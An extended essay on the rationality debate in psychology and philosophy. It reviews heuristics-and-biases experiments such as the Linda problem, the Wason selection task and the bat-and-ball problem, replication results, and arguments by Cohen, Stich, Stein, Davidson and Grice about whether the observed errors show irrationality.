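# Is human reasoning rational as a whole, despite the biases found in experiments?

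## The experiments and the conclusion drawn from them

Philosophers in a tradition that goes back at least to Aristotle have held that humans are rational by nature, while accepting that people reason badly when they are tired, drunk or enraged. In the early 1970s, a group of psychologists began to report results that were harder to reconcile with this view. They gave short problems in logic, probability and choice to sober, rested adults, many of them university students, and found that large numbers gave a wrong answer, usually the same one. Psychologists, philosophers and economists have argued ever since about what this implies for human reasoning in general.

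Researchers count a judgment right or wrong by a *normative standard*, which may be a law of logic, a theorem of probability, or the principle that one should choose the option with the highest expected utility (the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, and summed). In *Irrationality*, the philosophers Samuels and Stich (2015) use Edward Stein's name "Standard Picture" for the view that rationality consists in obeying such rules. The psychologist Ulrike Hahn, in a survey whose abstract appears in Information for Practice's *Human Rationality* (2025), points out that even research that only describes how people think has to refer to how they ought to think.

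### Three problems

In the Linda problem, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in the early 1980s, participants read about a woman of thirty-one who is single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared a great deal about discrimination and social justice, and went on anti-nuclear demonstrations. Participants then ranked eight statements about her by probability. One was that Linda is a bank teller, and another was that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement.

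The British psychologist Peter Wason devised the four-card selection task in the 1960s. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the sides facing up show E, K, 4 and 7. The experimenter states the rule that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. Participants must choose only the cards they need to turn over to find out whether the rule is true of these four.

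Shane Frederick's bat-and-ball problem is the shortest of the problems used in the experiments. A bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. How much does the ball cost?

Most people rank "feminist bank teller" as more probable than "bank teller". Samuels and Stich report that 89 per cent of participants with no training in statistics did so, as did 85 per cent of graduate students in decision science at Stanford's business school. Researchers score the opposite ranking as correct, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the first description cannot be more probable than the second. Psychologists call the majority answer the conjunction fallacy.

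In the card task, most people choose E alone, or E and 4. Researchers score E and 7 as correct, because only a card with a vowel on one side and an odd number on the other breaks the rule, and only E and 7 could turn out to be such a card. Turning over the 4 can't show that the rule is broken, because the rule allows either a vowel or a consonant on the other side. In ordinary student samples, about one participant in ten, often fewer, picks E and 7.

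In the bat-and-ball problem, nearly everyone thinks first of ten cents. The answer is five cents, which makes the bat $1.05. Kahneman (2003) reports Frederick's results in *Maps of Bounded Rationality*: 47 of 93 students at Princeton and 164 of 293 at the University of Michigan answered wrongly.

Many other experiments have produced results of this type. In an early one, Kahneman and Tversky told half their participants that a pool of 100 people contained 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told the other half the reverse. Everyone then read a description, supposedly of a man drawn at random from the pool, that gave no hint of his profession. The only useful information was the base rate, the proportion of engineers in the pool, yet both groups gave a median estimate of 50 per cent for the probability that he was an engineer. In another experiment, most participants facing an epidemic that threatened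 600 lives preferred a programme that would save 200 people for certain over a gamble with the same expected result. When the experimenters described the certain outcome as 400 deaths, most preferred the gamble.

### How the verdict changed

Psychologists had earlier read their data more favourably. In 1967 Cameron Peterson and Lee Roy Beach reviewed 110 studies in "Man as an intuitive statistician" and concluded that the laws of statistics gave a good first approximation to how people draw inferences. Ward Edwards, the leading figure in the field, thought people were decent but conservative users of Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, because they revised in the right direction but by too little. Psychologists in the 1960s thus already recognised errors, but treated them as modest deviations from a process that probability theory broadly described.

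Kahneman and Tversky rejected that description. By 1972 they were arguing that people were not Bayesians at all, conservative or otherwise. In a 1974 article in *Science*, they proposed instead that people judge uncertain matters by a few *heuristics*, which are simple rules for judging or choosing that ignore part of the available information. The article named three. Under representativeness, people judge how probable it is that a thing belongs to a class by how much it resembles the class; under availability, they judge how frequent something is by how easily examples come to mind; under anchoring, they adjust an estimate from a starting point and end up too close to it. Each rule works much of the time but goes wrong in predictable cases. A systematic, predictable departure of people's judgments from a normative standard is called a *cognitive bias*, and the research tradition became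 known as heuristics and biases.

The later Linda problem illustrates the method. One group of participants ranked eight statements about Linda by probability, and another ranked them by how closely she resembled the typical member of each class. In the first group, 89 per cent ranked "feminist bank teller" above "bank teller", as did 85 per cent of the second. Kahneman infers that people asked about probability had answered the easier question about resemblance.

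Part of the change lay in the experiments. In *The rationality wars*, a memoir by the programme's most persistent critic, Gigerenzer (2024) contrasts the written problems of the 1970s with an experiment that Tversky ran with Edwards in 1966. In that study, 24 people sat one at a time in front of a box with a random device and had 1,000 trials each, about an hour's work, to learn how it behaved. A written problem takes minutes and gives no chance to learn. Gigerenzer also cites a count by Tomás Lejarraga and Ralph Hertwig, which found that by 2020 other publications had cited the 1967 review 479 times and the 1974 article more than 15,000 times. He attributes the gap to citation bias. That may be part of the explanation, but an article that offers a new mechanism and memorable demonstrations will usually attract more citations than a review that finds the existing theory roughly right. His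 point about method seems stronger, since nobody could tell from the published verdicts alone whether people's reasoning or the way researchers tested it had changed. Researchers in both periods measured people against probability theory.

### What Kahneman did and did not claim

Other people drew the broadest conclusions first. Richard Nisbett and Eugene Borgida wrote in 1975 that the experiments had "bleak implications" for human rationality. A year later Paul Slovic and colleagues suggested that people lack the right mental programs for many important judgments because they never had the chance to evolve them. In 1987 *Newsweek* called most people "woefully muddled information processors".

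In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), Kahneman wrote that he often cringed when people said his work with Tversky had proved human choices irrational, since it had shown only that the economists' model of the rational agent describes people badly. In a 2003 article, he had similarly called the research a map of bounded rationality and described everyday judgments and choices as mostly intuitive, skilled and "reasonably successful". In *What Daniel Kahneman thought about economics*, Starmer and Sugden (2025) emphasize a sentence from the end of that article, which says that the central trait of the people he studied is "not that they reason poorly but that they often act intuitively".

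The 1974 article had already called the heuristics economical and usually effective, so Kahneman's disclaimer was not simply a retreat under criticism. Gigerenzer quotes harsher language from a 1971 paper, where Tversky and Kahneman speak of "a multitude of sins" and call certain intuitions "indefensible", but they were describing research psychologists who expected too much of small samples. Still, the disclaimer is limited. The 2003 article also describes "a profound incompatibility" between how intuition works and the normative standards for belief and choice, and Scientific American's *What Rational Really Means* quotes Kahneman as holding that some inconsistencies are "built into the design of our minds".

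Kahneman explained his view most fully in a 2014 interview with Herfeld, published as *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman*. Rational choice theory, he told her, defines rationality as coherence, meaning that a person's beliefs and choices agree with one another. He thought this too demanding, because no finite mind can achieve it, and too permissive, because an addict whose choices fit together counts as rational however much he will regret them. He thought people should aim for reasonableness, which takes account of their interests and of how they will later look back on a decision. He admitted that the idea was "very poorly defined", and Banerjee and Dold (2025), in *Kahneman's Tryst with Reasonableness*, agree that he never finished defining it. Yet in the same interview he said that he and Tversky had never doubted expected utility theory as a normative ideal. He therefore held that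 the standard is correct as logic and that people fall short of it, but that falling short matters much less to a human life than the phrase "systematic error" suggests.

### The argument in seven steps

Those who do conclude that people are irrational need more than the percentages. Their argument, with its assumptions written out, runs as follows.

1. People's answers to the problems depart, in large numbers and in a consistent direction, from a normative standard.
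2. That standard is the right one for the problem.
3. The participants understood the question as the experimenters meant it.
4. The participants were trying to get it right.
5. The error reflects the reasoning ability they have, and is not a slip.
6. They make the same error in ordinary life.
7. Therefore human reasoning is irrational.

Step 5 relies on a distinction that philosophers borrowed from linguistics. *Competence* is a person's reasoning ability, and *performance* is what the person does on a particular occasion, when fatigue, inattention or misunderstanding may interfere. Step 6 is a claim of *external validity*, the degree to which an experimental result holds outside the experiment.

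Critics dispute different steps for different problems. Those who defend the Linda answers mostly deny step 3 (perhaps people hear "bank teller" as "bank teller and not a feminist") or step 2, while much of the debate about the cards is about whether people do better with familiar material. Nobody disputes the arithmetic of the bat and the ball, so the disagreement there is mainly about steps 4 and 5. Students at Princeton can solve x + (x + 1.00) = 1.10, and Kahneman thinks they accepted a plausible figure without checking it. Whether that counts as a defect of ability depends on whether the ability to reason includes the habit of checking. A similar question arises for the Stanford students, who had certainly come across the conjunction rule.

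Step 6 needs more support than it usually gets. Tversky and Kahneman deliberately chose problems on which intuition conflicts with the rules of probability, much as a student of vision chooses figures that fool the eye. This is a sensible way to find out how a mechanism works, but a poor way to estimate how often it fails. We can't infer the share of errors in an ordinary day's judgments from the fact that 89 per cent of participants got the Linda problem wrong.

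The argument from each problem needs all seven steps, so a critic can stop it by refuting any one of them. A general defence of human reasoning needs either an objection that covers most of the problems or many separate objections. Even objections covering every problem would leave open whether people reason well.

### Which effects replicate

The first step is to check that the effects can be reproduced, since an effect that other laboratories cannot reproduce needs no explanation. The best-known biases have held up. Samuels and Stich describe the conjunction fallacy as remarkably robust over decades of repetition, and the low success rate on Wason's abstract cards is familiar to anyone who teaches the subject. In the first Many Labs project, in 2014, Richard Klein and colleagues repeated thirteen effects from across psychology in 36 samples with more than 6,000 participants. Ten replicated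 consistently, including anchoring, which was larger than in the original work; the epidemic problem, where the effect was about half its original size; the sunk-cost effect, in which people persist with something because they have already paid for it; and a form of the gambler's fallacy, in which people treat separate throws of dice as connected. In 2020 Kai Ruggeri and colleagues gave 4,098 people in 19 countries the 1979 questions on risky choice on which Kahneman and Tversky built prospect theory. The results replicated for 94 per cent of the items, though the effects were often weaker.

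Several well-known findings on social priming have failed to replicate. Advocates of social priming held that slight cues influence people's behaviour without their knowledge. In John Bargh's best-known experiment, published in 1996, students who had worked with words associated with old age reportedly walked away more slowly afterwards. Stéphane Doyen and colleagues failed to reproduce the result in 2012. Both of the priming effects in the Many Labs set also failed to replicate: a glimpse of the American flag did not make participants more conservative, and a picture of money did not make them more favourable to the existing social order. Kahneman had written admiringly about priming in his 2011 book. Gigerenzer reports that Kahneman conceded he had endorsed the research uncritically and wrote an open letter urging priming researchers to face the problem. *Kahneman in Quotes and Reflections*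 (Buttliere, Arvanitis and colleagues, 2024) reprints a line in which he called unusual openness to scrutiny "a small price to pay" for "restored credibility".

The failure of many social priming findings to replicate weakens the view that any passing cue can sway people. It barely affects the seven-step argument, because someone primed to walk slowly down a corridor has not broken a law of logic or probability.

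The evidence for availability is less clear. One of its original demonstrations asked whether certain consonants, K among them, occur more often as the first letter of an English word or as the third. Most participants wrongly said first, and Tversky and Kahneman explained that words beginning with K come to mind more easily. Gigerenzer reports that he, Peter Sedlmeier and Ralph Hertwig found no such systematic bias when they tried the task in 1998, and that nobody else had attempted a replication by the time he wrote. Neither a single success by the programme's founders nor a single failure by its opponents settles much.

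### Rational as a whole

Even if the well-replicated errors are real errors, human reasoning might still be rational as a whole. People who say so have meant at least three different things by it.

Some who call human reasoning rational mean that the underlying competence is sound. They hold that people tacitly grasp the right principles, and that mistakes come from whatever interferes when people apply them. Modern philosophers usually defend the Aristotelian position in this form, and step 5 directly contradicts it.

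Others call reasoning rational when people's usual methods succeed in their usual surroundings. Gigerenzer calls this fit between a way of reasoning and its environment *ecological rationality*. It is judged by *correspondence*, which means that judgments match the facts or that people succeed in what they are trying to do, rather than by coherence. A shopper who always buys the brand she recognises may do well for years and still fail a test of consistent preferences. Defenders of this view can accept that people make the errors found in the laboratory, and even that they have no grasp of the abstract principles, provided the errors seldom arise or do little harm elsewhere.

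A third group argues that people may reason well together, in arguments, juries, markets or scientific communities, even when they reason poorly alone. This *collective rationality* depends on how the members exchange information and correct mistakes, so sound individual competence is neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

These claims are all stronger than the claim that errors cancel on average because some people put a probability too low and others too high. We can write each person's estimate as the true value plus a shared bias *b* plus an individual error. If the individual errors are independent and centred on zero, their average shrinks towards zero as the number of people grows, and the average estimate approaches the true value plus *b*. Averaging therefore removes errors that differ from person to person, but it doesn't remove the shared bias, however large the group. When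 89 per cent of a group put the two descriptions of Linda in the wrong order, the group's average ranking has them in the wrong order as well.

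## Whether an experiment could show that people are irrational

The seven-step argument works only if the normative standard is correct and the errors reflect people's actual ability to reason. In *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?* (1981, reprinted in 2008), the Oxford philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen argued that no experiment could establish both. He held that people's own intuitions are the only evidence of what the right standard is, so their underlying ability cannot fall short of it.

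Cohen began with a puzzle about psychologists' reports that people lack the right mental programs for judging probability. The students who failed the tests went on to staff the institutions of a modern society. That alone proves little, because institutions have written procedures, training and colleagues who catch mistakes, and might work well even if their staff reason poorly unaided. Cohen's main argument does not depend on this puzzle.

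### Cohen's argument

1. To call a piece of reasoning fallacious, we need a normative standard that it breaks.
2. The evidence for such a standard is people's intuitions about particular cases, and the correct standard is the simplest set of rules that accounts for most of them.
3. A psychological theory of people's reasoning competence has to account for the same intuitions, and it simplifies them in the same way.
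4. The two theories therefore contain the same rules.
5. So people's competence cannot depart from the correct standard, and their errors are errors of performance.

Cohen used "intuition" to mean an immediate and untutored inclination to judge that something is so, for instance that a conclusion follows from its premises. His argument depends mostly on the claim that intuitions are the evidence for a standard of reasoning, which he defended by ruling out the alternatives. Natural science cannot supply the standard, because it describes how people think and not how they ought to think. Mathematical proof cannot supply it either, because a logician can prove that a system of rules is consistent without showing that arguments in ordinary speech should obey it.

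Both theories idealise by ignoring scattered intuitions that don't fit, much as the gas laws ignore the small deviations of real gases. Cohen wrote that if psychologists seemed to find a competence that differed from the standard, this "would just generate evidence that called for a revision" of the standard.

Cohen accepted that people can reason badly in practice. He attributed some of the reported errors, including those in the card task, to illusions, in which the conditions of a problem lead people into error despite their sound ability to reason. He attributed others to a lack of education, where a problem calls for mathematics that the participants never learned. He blamed the rest on the experimenters, who in his view had misapplied a standard or chosen the wrong one.

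### Reflective equilibrium and the analogy with grammar

Cohen's account of how we justify a standard comes from the American philosopher Nelson Goodman. In the 1950s Goodman argued that we justify a rule of inference by its agreement with the particular inferences we accept, and a particular inference by its agreement with the rules we accept. He admitted that this looks "flagrantly circular" but thought the circle harmless, because we keep adjusting the rules and inferences until they agree. John Rawls later named the end state *reflective equilibrium* and made the method famous in moral philosophy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, people who use the method should also weigh any relevant arguments and theories as they make these adjustments.

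When a rule conflicts with a judgment, people can revise either one. Someone who accepts the rule that whatever regularly comes before an event causes it will have to conclude that crowing cocks make the sun rise, and will drop the rule. In other cases people revise the judgment. Leonard Savage, who gave expected utility theory its modern axioms, once made choices between gambles that violated one of those axioms. When he worked out the conflict, he kept the axiom and changed his choice.

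Cohen understood competence as linguists do. On Noam Chomsky's account, speakers of a language have tacitly learned rules that determine which strings of words are grammatical. They still produce ungrammatical sentences, because their tongues slip, their attention lapses or they forget how a long sentence began. Linguists learn about the mind from these errors, but they do not conclude that native speakers of French have a defective grasp of French. Cohen thought that psychologists can likewise learn about the mind from errors of reasoning, but should not conclude that people's competence at reasoning is defective.

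Stich (1985), in *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal*, uses a weak point in the analogy against Cohen. French and Korean speakers have different linguistic competences, and nobody asks which one is correct. If people's reasoning competences also differ, Cohen's method produces several standards, but people do ask which way of reasoning is correct. Stich considers two replies. Cohen could say that each person's competence is right for that person, but then a stupid inference becomes acceptable if it fits someone's habits. Or he could side with the majority, but then a widespread mistake would count as correct reasoning.

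Cohen suggested that reasoning competence may be innate, in which case everybody might share it. Stich replies that only evidence about people's intuitions and practice could show this. He seems right, so part of Cohen's supposedly conceptual argument depends on an empirical result.

### A fallacy that might survive reflection

A year before Cohen's article, Stich and Nisbett (1980) argued against Goodman in *Justification and the Psychology of Human Reasoning* that a bad rule can pass the test of reflective equilibrium. Their main example is the gambler's fallacy, the rule that in a fair game an outcome becomes more probable each time it fails to occur. Many gamblers bet in accordance with this rule, and Stich and Nisbett expect that most of them would endorse it if asked. Henry Coppée, a professor of philosophy, endorsed it in an 1874 logic textbook, writing that if one face of a die keeps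 failing to appear, "the chances of its coming up are stronger and stronger".

The rule is sensible in some situations. The longer someone waits for a working lift, the more likely it is to arrive in the next few seconds. Stich and Nisbett suggest that gamblers may apply the same expectation to dice, where it is wrong.

They also describe experiments in which people judge whether a treatment works from figures like these:

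| | Cured | Not cured |
|---|---|---|
| Treated | 581 | 83 |
| Untreated | 287 | 41 |

Many participants conclude that the treatment helps, citing the 581 cures. The cure rate is 87.5 per cent in both rows, so the figures are no evidence that the treatment has any effect. Here too, people seem ready to defend their rule that if B often follows A, then A makes B more likely.

A follower of Goodman can answer that none of these people has reflected enough. Stich and Nisbett agree that argument often changes minds. When they asked believers in the gambler's fallacy whether earlier throws of the dice cause later ones, people usually saw the difficulty and gave up the rule. But they also led some people who had rejected the fallacy to doubt themselves, by arguing that a fair coin must come up heads about half the time in the long run, so extra tails must follow a run of heads. They stopped before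 anyone was converted, "for obvious moral reasons". They conclude that the rule a person settles on depends on who guides the reflection.

The argument for the gambler's fallacy is the weaker of the two, though. Suppose a fair coin lands heads ten times in a row. In the next 990 tosses we should expect 495 heads, which makes 505 in 1,000, or 50.5 per cent. The proportion moves towards a half without any extra tails, because the early run becomes a small share of the total. Someone who knew enough arithmetic and reflected for long enough would find the flaw in the argument, but Stich and Nisbett have mostly anecdotes about whether ordinary people would find it unaided. Their evidence shows that people reason according to bad rules, but not nearly as clearly which rules they would keep after careful thought.

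Stich (1988), in *Reflective Equilibrium, Analytic Epistemology and the Problem of Cognitive Diversity*, argues that the gap in the evidence does not matter. If being justified consists in passing the test of reflective equilibrium, no bad rule could pass it, yet someone could surely reflect at length and still accept the gambler's fallacy.

Stich (1991), in *Evaluating Cognitive Strategies*, quotes two replies from Cohen. The first is that everyone in the dispute believes that the correct rules can in principle be taught to anyone. Stich answers that this is plainly false of some people with severe dementia or intellectual disability, and that Cohen never explains "in principle". This is a fair point against a claim about everybody, but Cohen was describing normal adults. The second reply is that reflection on ethics may end in rival equilibria, because different people may value different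 possible worlds, but reflection on reasoning should not, because "there is only one world to be known". Stich admits that Cohen may be on to something here. But this reply creates a problem for Cohen, because if the actual behaviour of dice decides between two sets of rules that people accept on reflection, then a rule's correctness depends on more than agreement with intuition.

Stich and Nisbett first repaired the account by counting only the reflective equilibrium of experts. This explains why the crap shooter in Las Vegas is wrong and how psychologists can find fault with most people's reasoning, much as a physicist can find fault with most people's ideas about motion. But it is hard to say who the experts are, since Coppée, who had a professorship and a textbook, would seem to qualify. Stich and Nisbett also noticed that this version makes a person who says "the experts reject this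 rule, but it is justified" contradict himself, when he may merely be stubborn, or even right. They finally proposed that to call a rule justified is to say that it fits the reflective practice of whichever people the speaker thinks appropriate, which would leave some disputes about reasoning with no rational resolution.

### Where the standard and the competence come apart

Edward Stein, who coined the name "Standard Picture", found a different gap in Cohen's argument. It concerns how much people should take into account when they reflect. In *narrow* reflective equilibrium, people fit rules to their initial judgments with only minor changes. In *wide* reflective equilibrium, they also consider rival principles, the arguments for each, and relevant theories from philosophy and science, and they may give up any of their initial judgments.

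Stein (1994), in *Rationality and Reflective Equilibrium*, concludes that Cohen's argument does not establish that people are rational. In his fuller 1996 book, he argues that a standard of rationality reached by wide reflective equilibrium can differ from ordinary competence. A theory of competence describes the rules that produce a person's intuitions. The standard depends on much more than intuitions, including the mathematics of long runs and the physics of dice. A gambler's intuitions can therefore follow a rule that differs from the standard, even though reflection produced the standard.

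If Cohen falls back on narrow equilibrium, the standard and the competence match, but only because nothing outside a person's intuitions can correct those intuitions. Coppée's rule is then as good as any other. A defender might reply that human beings also produced mathematics and physics, so these too belong to human competence. But a few people worked out probability theory, on paper and in correspondence, from the seventeenth century onwards. Their success shows what people can achieve together over a long time, and we can't credit the average participant in an experiment with it.

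Stein's *Without Good Reason* (1996) concludes that the question of human rationality has to be answered empirically, with the full resources of cognitive science.

### What a competence that cannot fail would explain

The journal Behavioral and Brain Sciences published Cohen's article in 1981 with twenty-nine commentaries. The commentators included Wason, Kahneman and Tversky, whose experiments Cohen was discussing. Kahneman complained that Cohen's scheme allowed only "pardonable errors by subjects and unpardonable ones by psychologists". He and Tversky returned to the matter in 1983 in "Can irrationality be intelligently discussed?", and Cohen replied with "Can irrationality be discussed accurately?"

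The commentators asked what a competence of this kind would explain. Linguists credit speakers with particular rules because those rules predict which sentences the speakers will accept, so speakers' judgments will show when a linguist has proposed the wrong rules. On Cohen's account, nothing participants did could show that their competence differed from the standard. If 89 per cent of them rank the descriptions of Linda correctly, they display their competence, and if 89 per cent rank them wrongly, something has interfered with it. Only a theory of interference would then explain the answers, and in this case that is the sort of theory Kahneman and Tversky were trying to write.

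The philosopher Jerry Fodor suggested that people's logical competence might be a mental representation of the laws of logic, which would be one of many causes of their beliefs. He thought we should accept this hypothesis if, combined with independently supported theories of memory, attention and so on, it best explains what people believe and do. Stich points out that the same method could lead us to conclude that people have a peculiar or faulty logic in their heads. On Fodor's account, then, experiments can count for or against the claim that people's competence is sound.

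### Charity

Some philosophers have argued that people must be rational because we could not otherwise ascribe beliefs to them. Donald Davidson argued that to interpret what someone says, we have to assume that most of the person's beliefs are true and consistent with one another, an assumption called the *principle of charity*. If our translation of a stranger's remarks made them all false and inconsistent, we should suspect the translation.

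Daniel Dennett went further, arguing that when we explain what people do by their beliefs and desires, we treat them as having the beliefs and desires they ought to have, given their senses, needs and history. When someone contradicts himself, Dennett wrote, "there is no coherent intentional description of such an impasse", meaning that no account in terms of beliefs will quite fit. It follows that anything that draws inferences draws them rationally, and that experimenters who reported irrational inferences must have misdescribed what they saw.

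Read strictly, Dennett's account allows no irrationality, which makes it hard to believe. Nearly everyone holds some inconsistent beliefs and so would not qualify as a believer. Stich's counterexample comes from an early version of the card task, in which only five of 128 university students chose correctly. Each card had a left half and a right half, one of them covered, and the rule was that any card with a circle on its left half also has one on its right half. Many participants asked to uncover only one card. The experimenters then uncovered a second card, which broke the rule. Many participants agreed that this card made the rule false but still insisted that they had not needed to see it. Their position is odd, but we can easily say what they believed.

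Stich proposes that we can ascribe beliefs to creatures enough like us, so we can describe any mistake we can imagine making. Davidson's own view is close to this, since he also requires similarity, not perfection. But he also argued that most of our beliefs must be true, because an all-knowing interpreter could understand us only by sharing most of them. Stich objects that this assumes such an interpreter could understand us, which is the point in dispute.

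Davidson's principle of charity is compatible with every error found in the experiments. Someone who ranks the Linda descriptions in the wrong order still believes that Linda is a woman, that bank tellers work in banks and that feminists favour equal treatment of women. We need thousands of such shared beliefs to understand one another, and participants have them, so they could fail every test of probability and remain intelligible. The principle is still useful as advice to experimenters. When many adults seem to deny something obvious, it is worth checking whether they understood the question differently, but only a check can show that they did.

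### Natural selection

Some philosophers also try to settle the question in advance by appealing to evolution. They argue that true beliefs help an animal survive, so natural selection should favour ways of reasoning that generally produce true beliefs, and that such reasoning is rational. Dennett hinted at this argument, and Fodor put it bluntly when he wrote that organisms "either know the elements of logic or become posthumous". *From Is to Ought* (2016) calls the adaptationist view that human thinking is rational a priori "Panglossian", after Voltaire's incurable optimist.

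Stich rejects both premises. Against the claim that selection favours true beliefs, he cites experiments in which John Garcia gave rats food or water with a distinctive flavour and then made them ill with radiation. After a single episode the rats avoided the flavour, and other laboratories found the effect even when the radiation came twelve hours after the meal. The rats did not learn to avoid the cage or pellets of an unusual size. They behaved as if they believed the flavour would make them ill, and in the laboratory that belief was false. In the wild such a belief may be false more often than not, since many illnesses have nothing to do with food.

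Such a rule could evolve because some mistakes do more harm than others. Suppose a rat loses one unit of fitness by avoiding a harmless food and a hundred by eating a poisonous one. Avoiding a suspect food is then better on average whenever the chance that it is poisonous is above one in 101. If two in every hundred suspect foods are poisonous, a rat that avoids them all is wrong ninety-eight times but loses only 98 units, while a rat that eats them all loses 200. Selection acts on reproductive success, so a habit that leads to the right choice when the stakes are high can spread even if another habit would be right more often.

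Stich argues against the claim that generally reliable reasoning is rational, starting with the example of a toad. One species learns in a single trial to avoid a noxious millipede, but will keep swallowing metal pellets rolled past it until it is full. Its way of judging food works well for the things toads ordinarily meet. People also use methods in situations where they don't work. Richard Nisbett and Lee Ross described how people expect causes to resemble their effects, so that a great event must have a great cause. They found the same assumption in reports that the Azande, a people of central Africa, treated ringworm with fowl droppings, which look like ringworm. This rule of thumb may have helped early humans, but it is a poor guide to the causes of cancer.

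The evolutionary argument allows mistakes wherever one kind of error does much less harm than the other, and wherever people face problems that their ancestors did not, such as written questions about percentages. Evolution does make it unlikely that a creature would reason badly about the matters on which its survival regularly depended, but nobody in the heuristics-and-biases programme claimed that humans do.

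### Telling a slip from a defect

If no argument guarantees a sound competence in advance, defenders can still use the distinction between competence and performance, but only case by case. In *Rationality and Psychology*, Samuels and Stich (2004) separate three claims based on the experiments. The mildest is that intuitive judgments regularly depart from the standard. A stronger one is that people often depart from it because they rely on heuristics. The strongest is that untrained people have nothing better than such heuristics to rely on. Only the last is a claim about competence, and Samuels and Stich think it goes too far, because someone who uses a poor method may also have a better one.

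Stich concedes to Cohen that it is often hard to tell how far an answer reflects a person's competence, and how far it reflects motivation, attention or the limits of short-term memory. Even a shared and predictable error can be one of performance rather than competence. Most English speakers reject "The mouse the cat the dog chased bit died" as ungrammatical, although it follows the rules of English and means that the dog chased the cat, the cat bit the mouse, and the mouse died. Linguists put the error down to memory, because readers can work the sentence out with time and a pencil. Mere inattention can't explain the error in the Linda problem, though, since people answering at random would get the order right about half the time, and far fewer did.

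An error looks like more than a slip if it persists after the likely sources of interference are gone, or if people defend the rule behind it. The Linda problem puts little strain on memory, since both descriptions are on the page. Tversky and Kahneman also gave students two arguments about Linda. One was that she is more likely to be a bank teller, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The other was that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller, because her description fits an active feminist better than it fits someone who works in a bank. About two thirds found the argument from resemblance more convincing. The participants who kept defending their choice of cards are a similar case. Neither group had much time or help to reconsider, so the results don't show that the mistakes would survive full reflection, but we should not expect such results from slips of the tongue.

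People can also keep a belief by following a rule they would probably reject. In an experiment that Stich describes, Lee Ross and colleagues asked participants to tell real suicide notes from fakes and gave them invented scores. The experimenters later explained that the scores were false and showed each participant the sheet that had assigned them in advance. Participants who had received high scores still rated their ability much higher than those who had received average scores. Few people would defend the principle that one should go on believing something after its only evidence has been discredited. Cohen could therefore count this as a failure of performance, but the example shows that a sound competence may have little effect on what people actually believe.

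It also matters which explanation is simpler. The Oxford philosopher J. D. Kenyon, reviewing Stein's book for *Times Higher Education*, thought that a defender of reason can hope to win on this point because the norms of good reasoning are simpler than the patterns of error. That hope is reasonable when each error needs its own explanation, but weaker when one heuristic predicts both people's right answers and their wrong ones, as Kahneman and Tversky claimed representativeness does.

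Evidence can also support the view that people are rational. In a 2022 study, "When Choices Are Mistakes", Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck asked people which axioms they wanted their choices to obey, then had them choose between lotteries. When people's choices broke an axiom they had endorsed, the experimenters pointed out the conflict and let them reconsider. Many changed their choices to fit the axiom, as Savage had done.

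## What participants take the question to mean

Step 3 of the argument assumes that participants understood the question as the experimenters meant it. If many of them sensibly answered a different question, their answers are not evidence of bad reasoning. This objection is stronger when a theory of how people interpret what others say supports it, and most critics use the theory of the British philosopher Paul Grice.

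### How listeners go beyond the words

In lectures in 1967, Grice described conversation as a cooperative activity. Speakers usually say what they believe to be true, give as much information as the listener needs, keep to the point and speak clearly. Listeners rely on this to work out what a speaker means. Suppose a driver has run out of petrol and a passer-by says there is a garage round the corner. The driver infers that the garage is probably open, because the remark would otherwise be useless. Grice called this implied meaning an *implicature*. It doesn't follow logically from the words, since the passer-by could add "but it has just closed" without contradicting himself.

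Participants in an experiment can reasonably assume that the experimenter wrote each sentence for a purpose. In the Linda problem this assumption misleads them, because the rules of probability place "bank teller" above "feminist bank teller" whatever the description of Linda says. Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, argue that participants therefore look for an interpretation that makes the description relevant. They might take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist, or "probable" to mean something like "plausible".

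### The Linda experiments

Most participants break the conjunction rule, P(A and B) ≤ P(A). Whenever A is true, B is either true or false, so P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B), and the last term cannot be negative. If 5 of every 100 women like Linda are bank tellers, at most 5 are feminist bank tellers. The rule holds whether or not A and B are related. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, add that it holds in several rival theories of probability, including Cohen's, so a critic can't avoid it by adopting one of those theories.

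Tversky and Kahneman tested the rule that two things together cannot be more probable than either one alone, and they made its relevance increasingly obvious. At first, one group ranked a list that included "bank teller" and another ranked a list that included "bank teller and active in the feminist movement". Other participants ranked a list with both. Seeing both statements made no difference, although Tversky and Kahneman had expected these participants to notice the overlap and apply the rule. Among students without training in statistics, the longer statement had an average rank of 3.3 in both arrangements (1 being the most probable), ahead of the shorter one at 4.4. Tversky and Kahneman then removed all the other statements and asked 142 students which of the two was more probable, and 85 per cent chose the longer one.

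### "Bank teller" heard as "bank teller and not a feminist"

When a speaker offers "bank teller" as an alternative to "bank teller and active in the feminist movement", a listener may well take the first option to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. On that reading, neither description includes the other, so the majority who judge the second more probable break no rule of probability.

To make this reading less likely, Tversky and Kahneman asked 119 students to rate the probability of each statement on a scale from 1 to 9, instead of choosing between them. Still, 82 per cent rated the longer statement higher. For another group, they added to the shorter statement that it applied "whether or not" Linda was an active feminist, and the share of errors fell to 57 per cent. This suggests that this reading explains some of the answers but not most.

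Hertwig and Gigerenzer review other researchers' mixed results with similar rewordings. Messer and Griggs reduced errors from 77 to 56 per cent with nearly the same phrase. Macdonald and Gilhooly wrote that Linda "may or may not be" active in the movement and asked what would probably be true of her in ten years; errors fell from 75 to 21 per cent. Morier and Borgida added "a bank teller who is not a feminist" to the list, which should have made the contrast plain, but errors fell only from 80 to 77 per cent.

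Dulany and Hilton asked 61 people who had done the Linda problem how they had understood "bank teller". Thirty-two had broken the conjunction rule, but only 16 of these said they had taken the phrase literally, so by this count 26 per cent of the 61 had made a real error. That is probably too low, because the participants had already given their answers and might have picked the reading that justified them.

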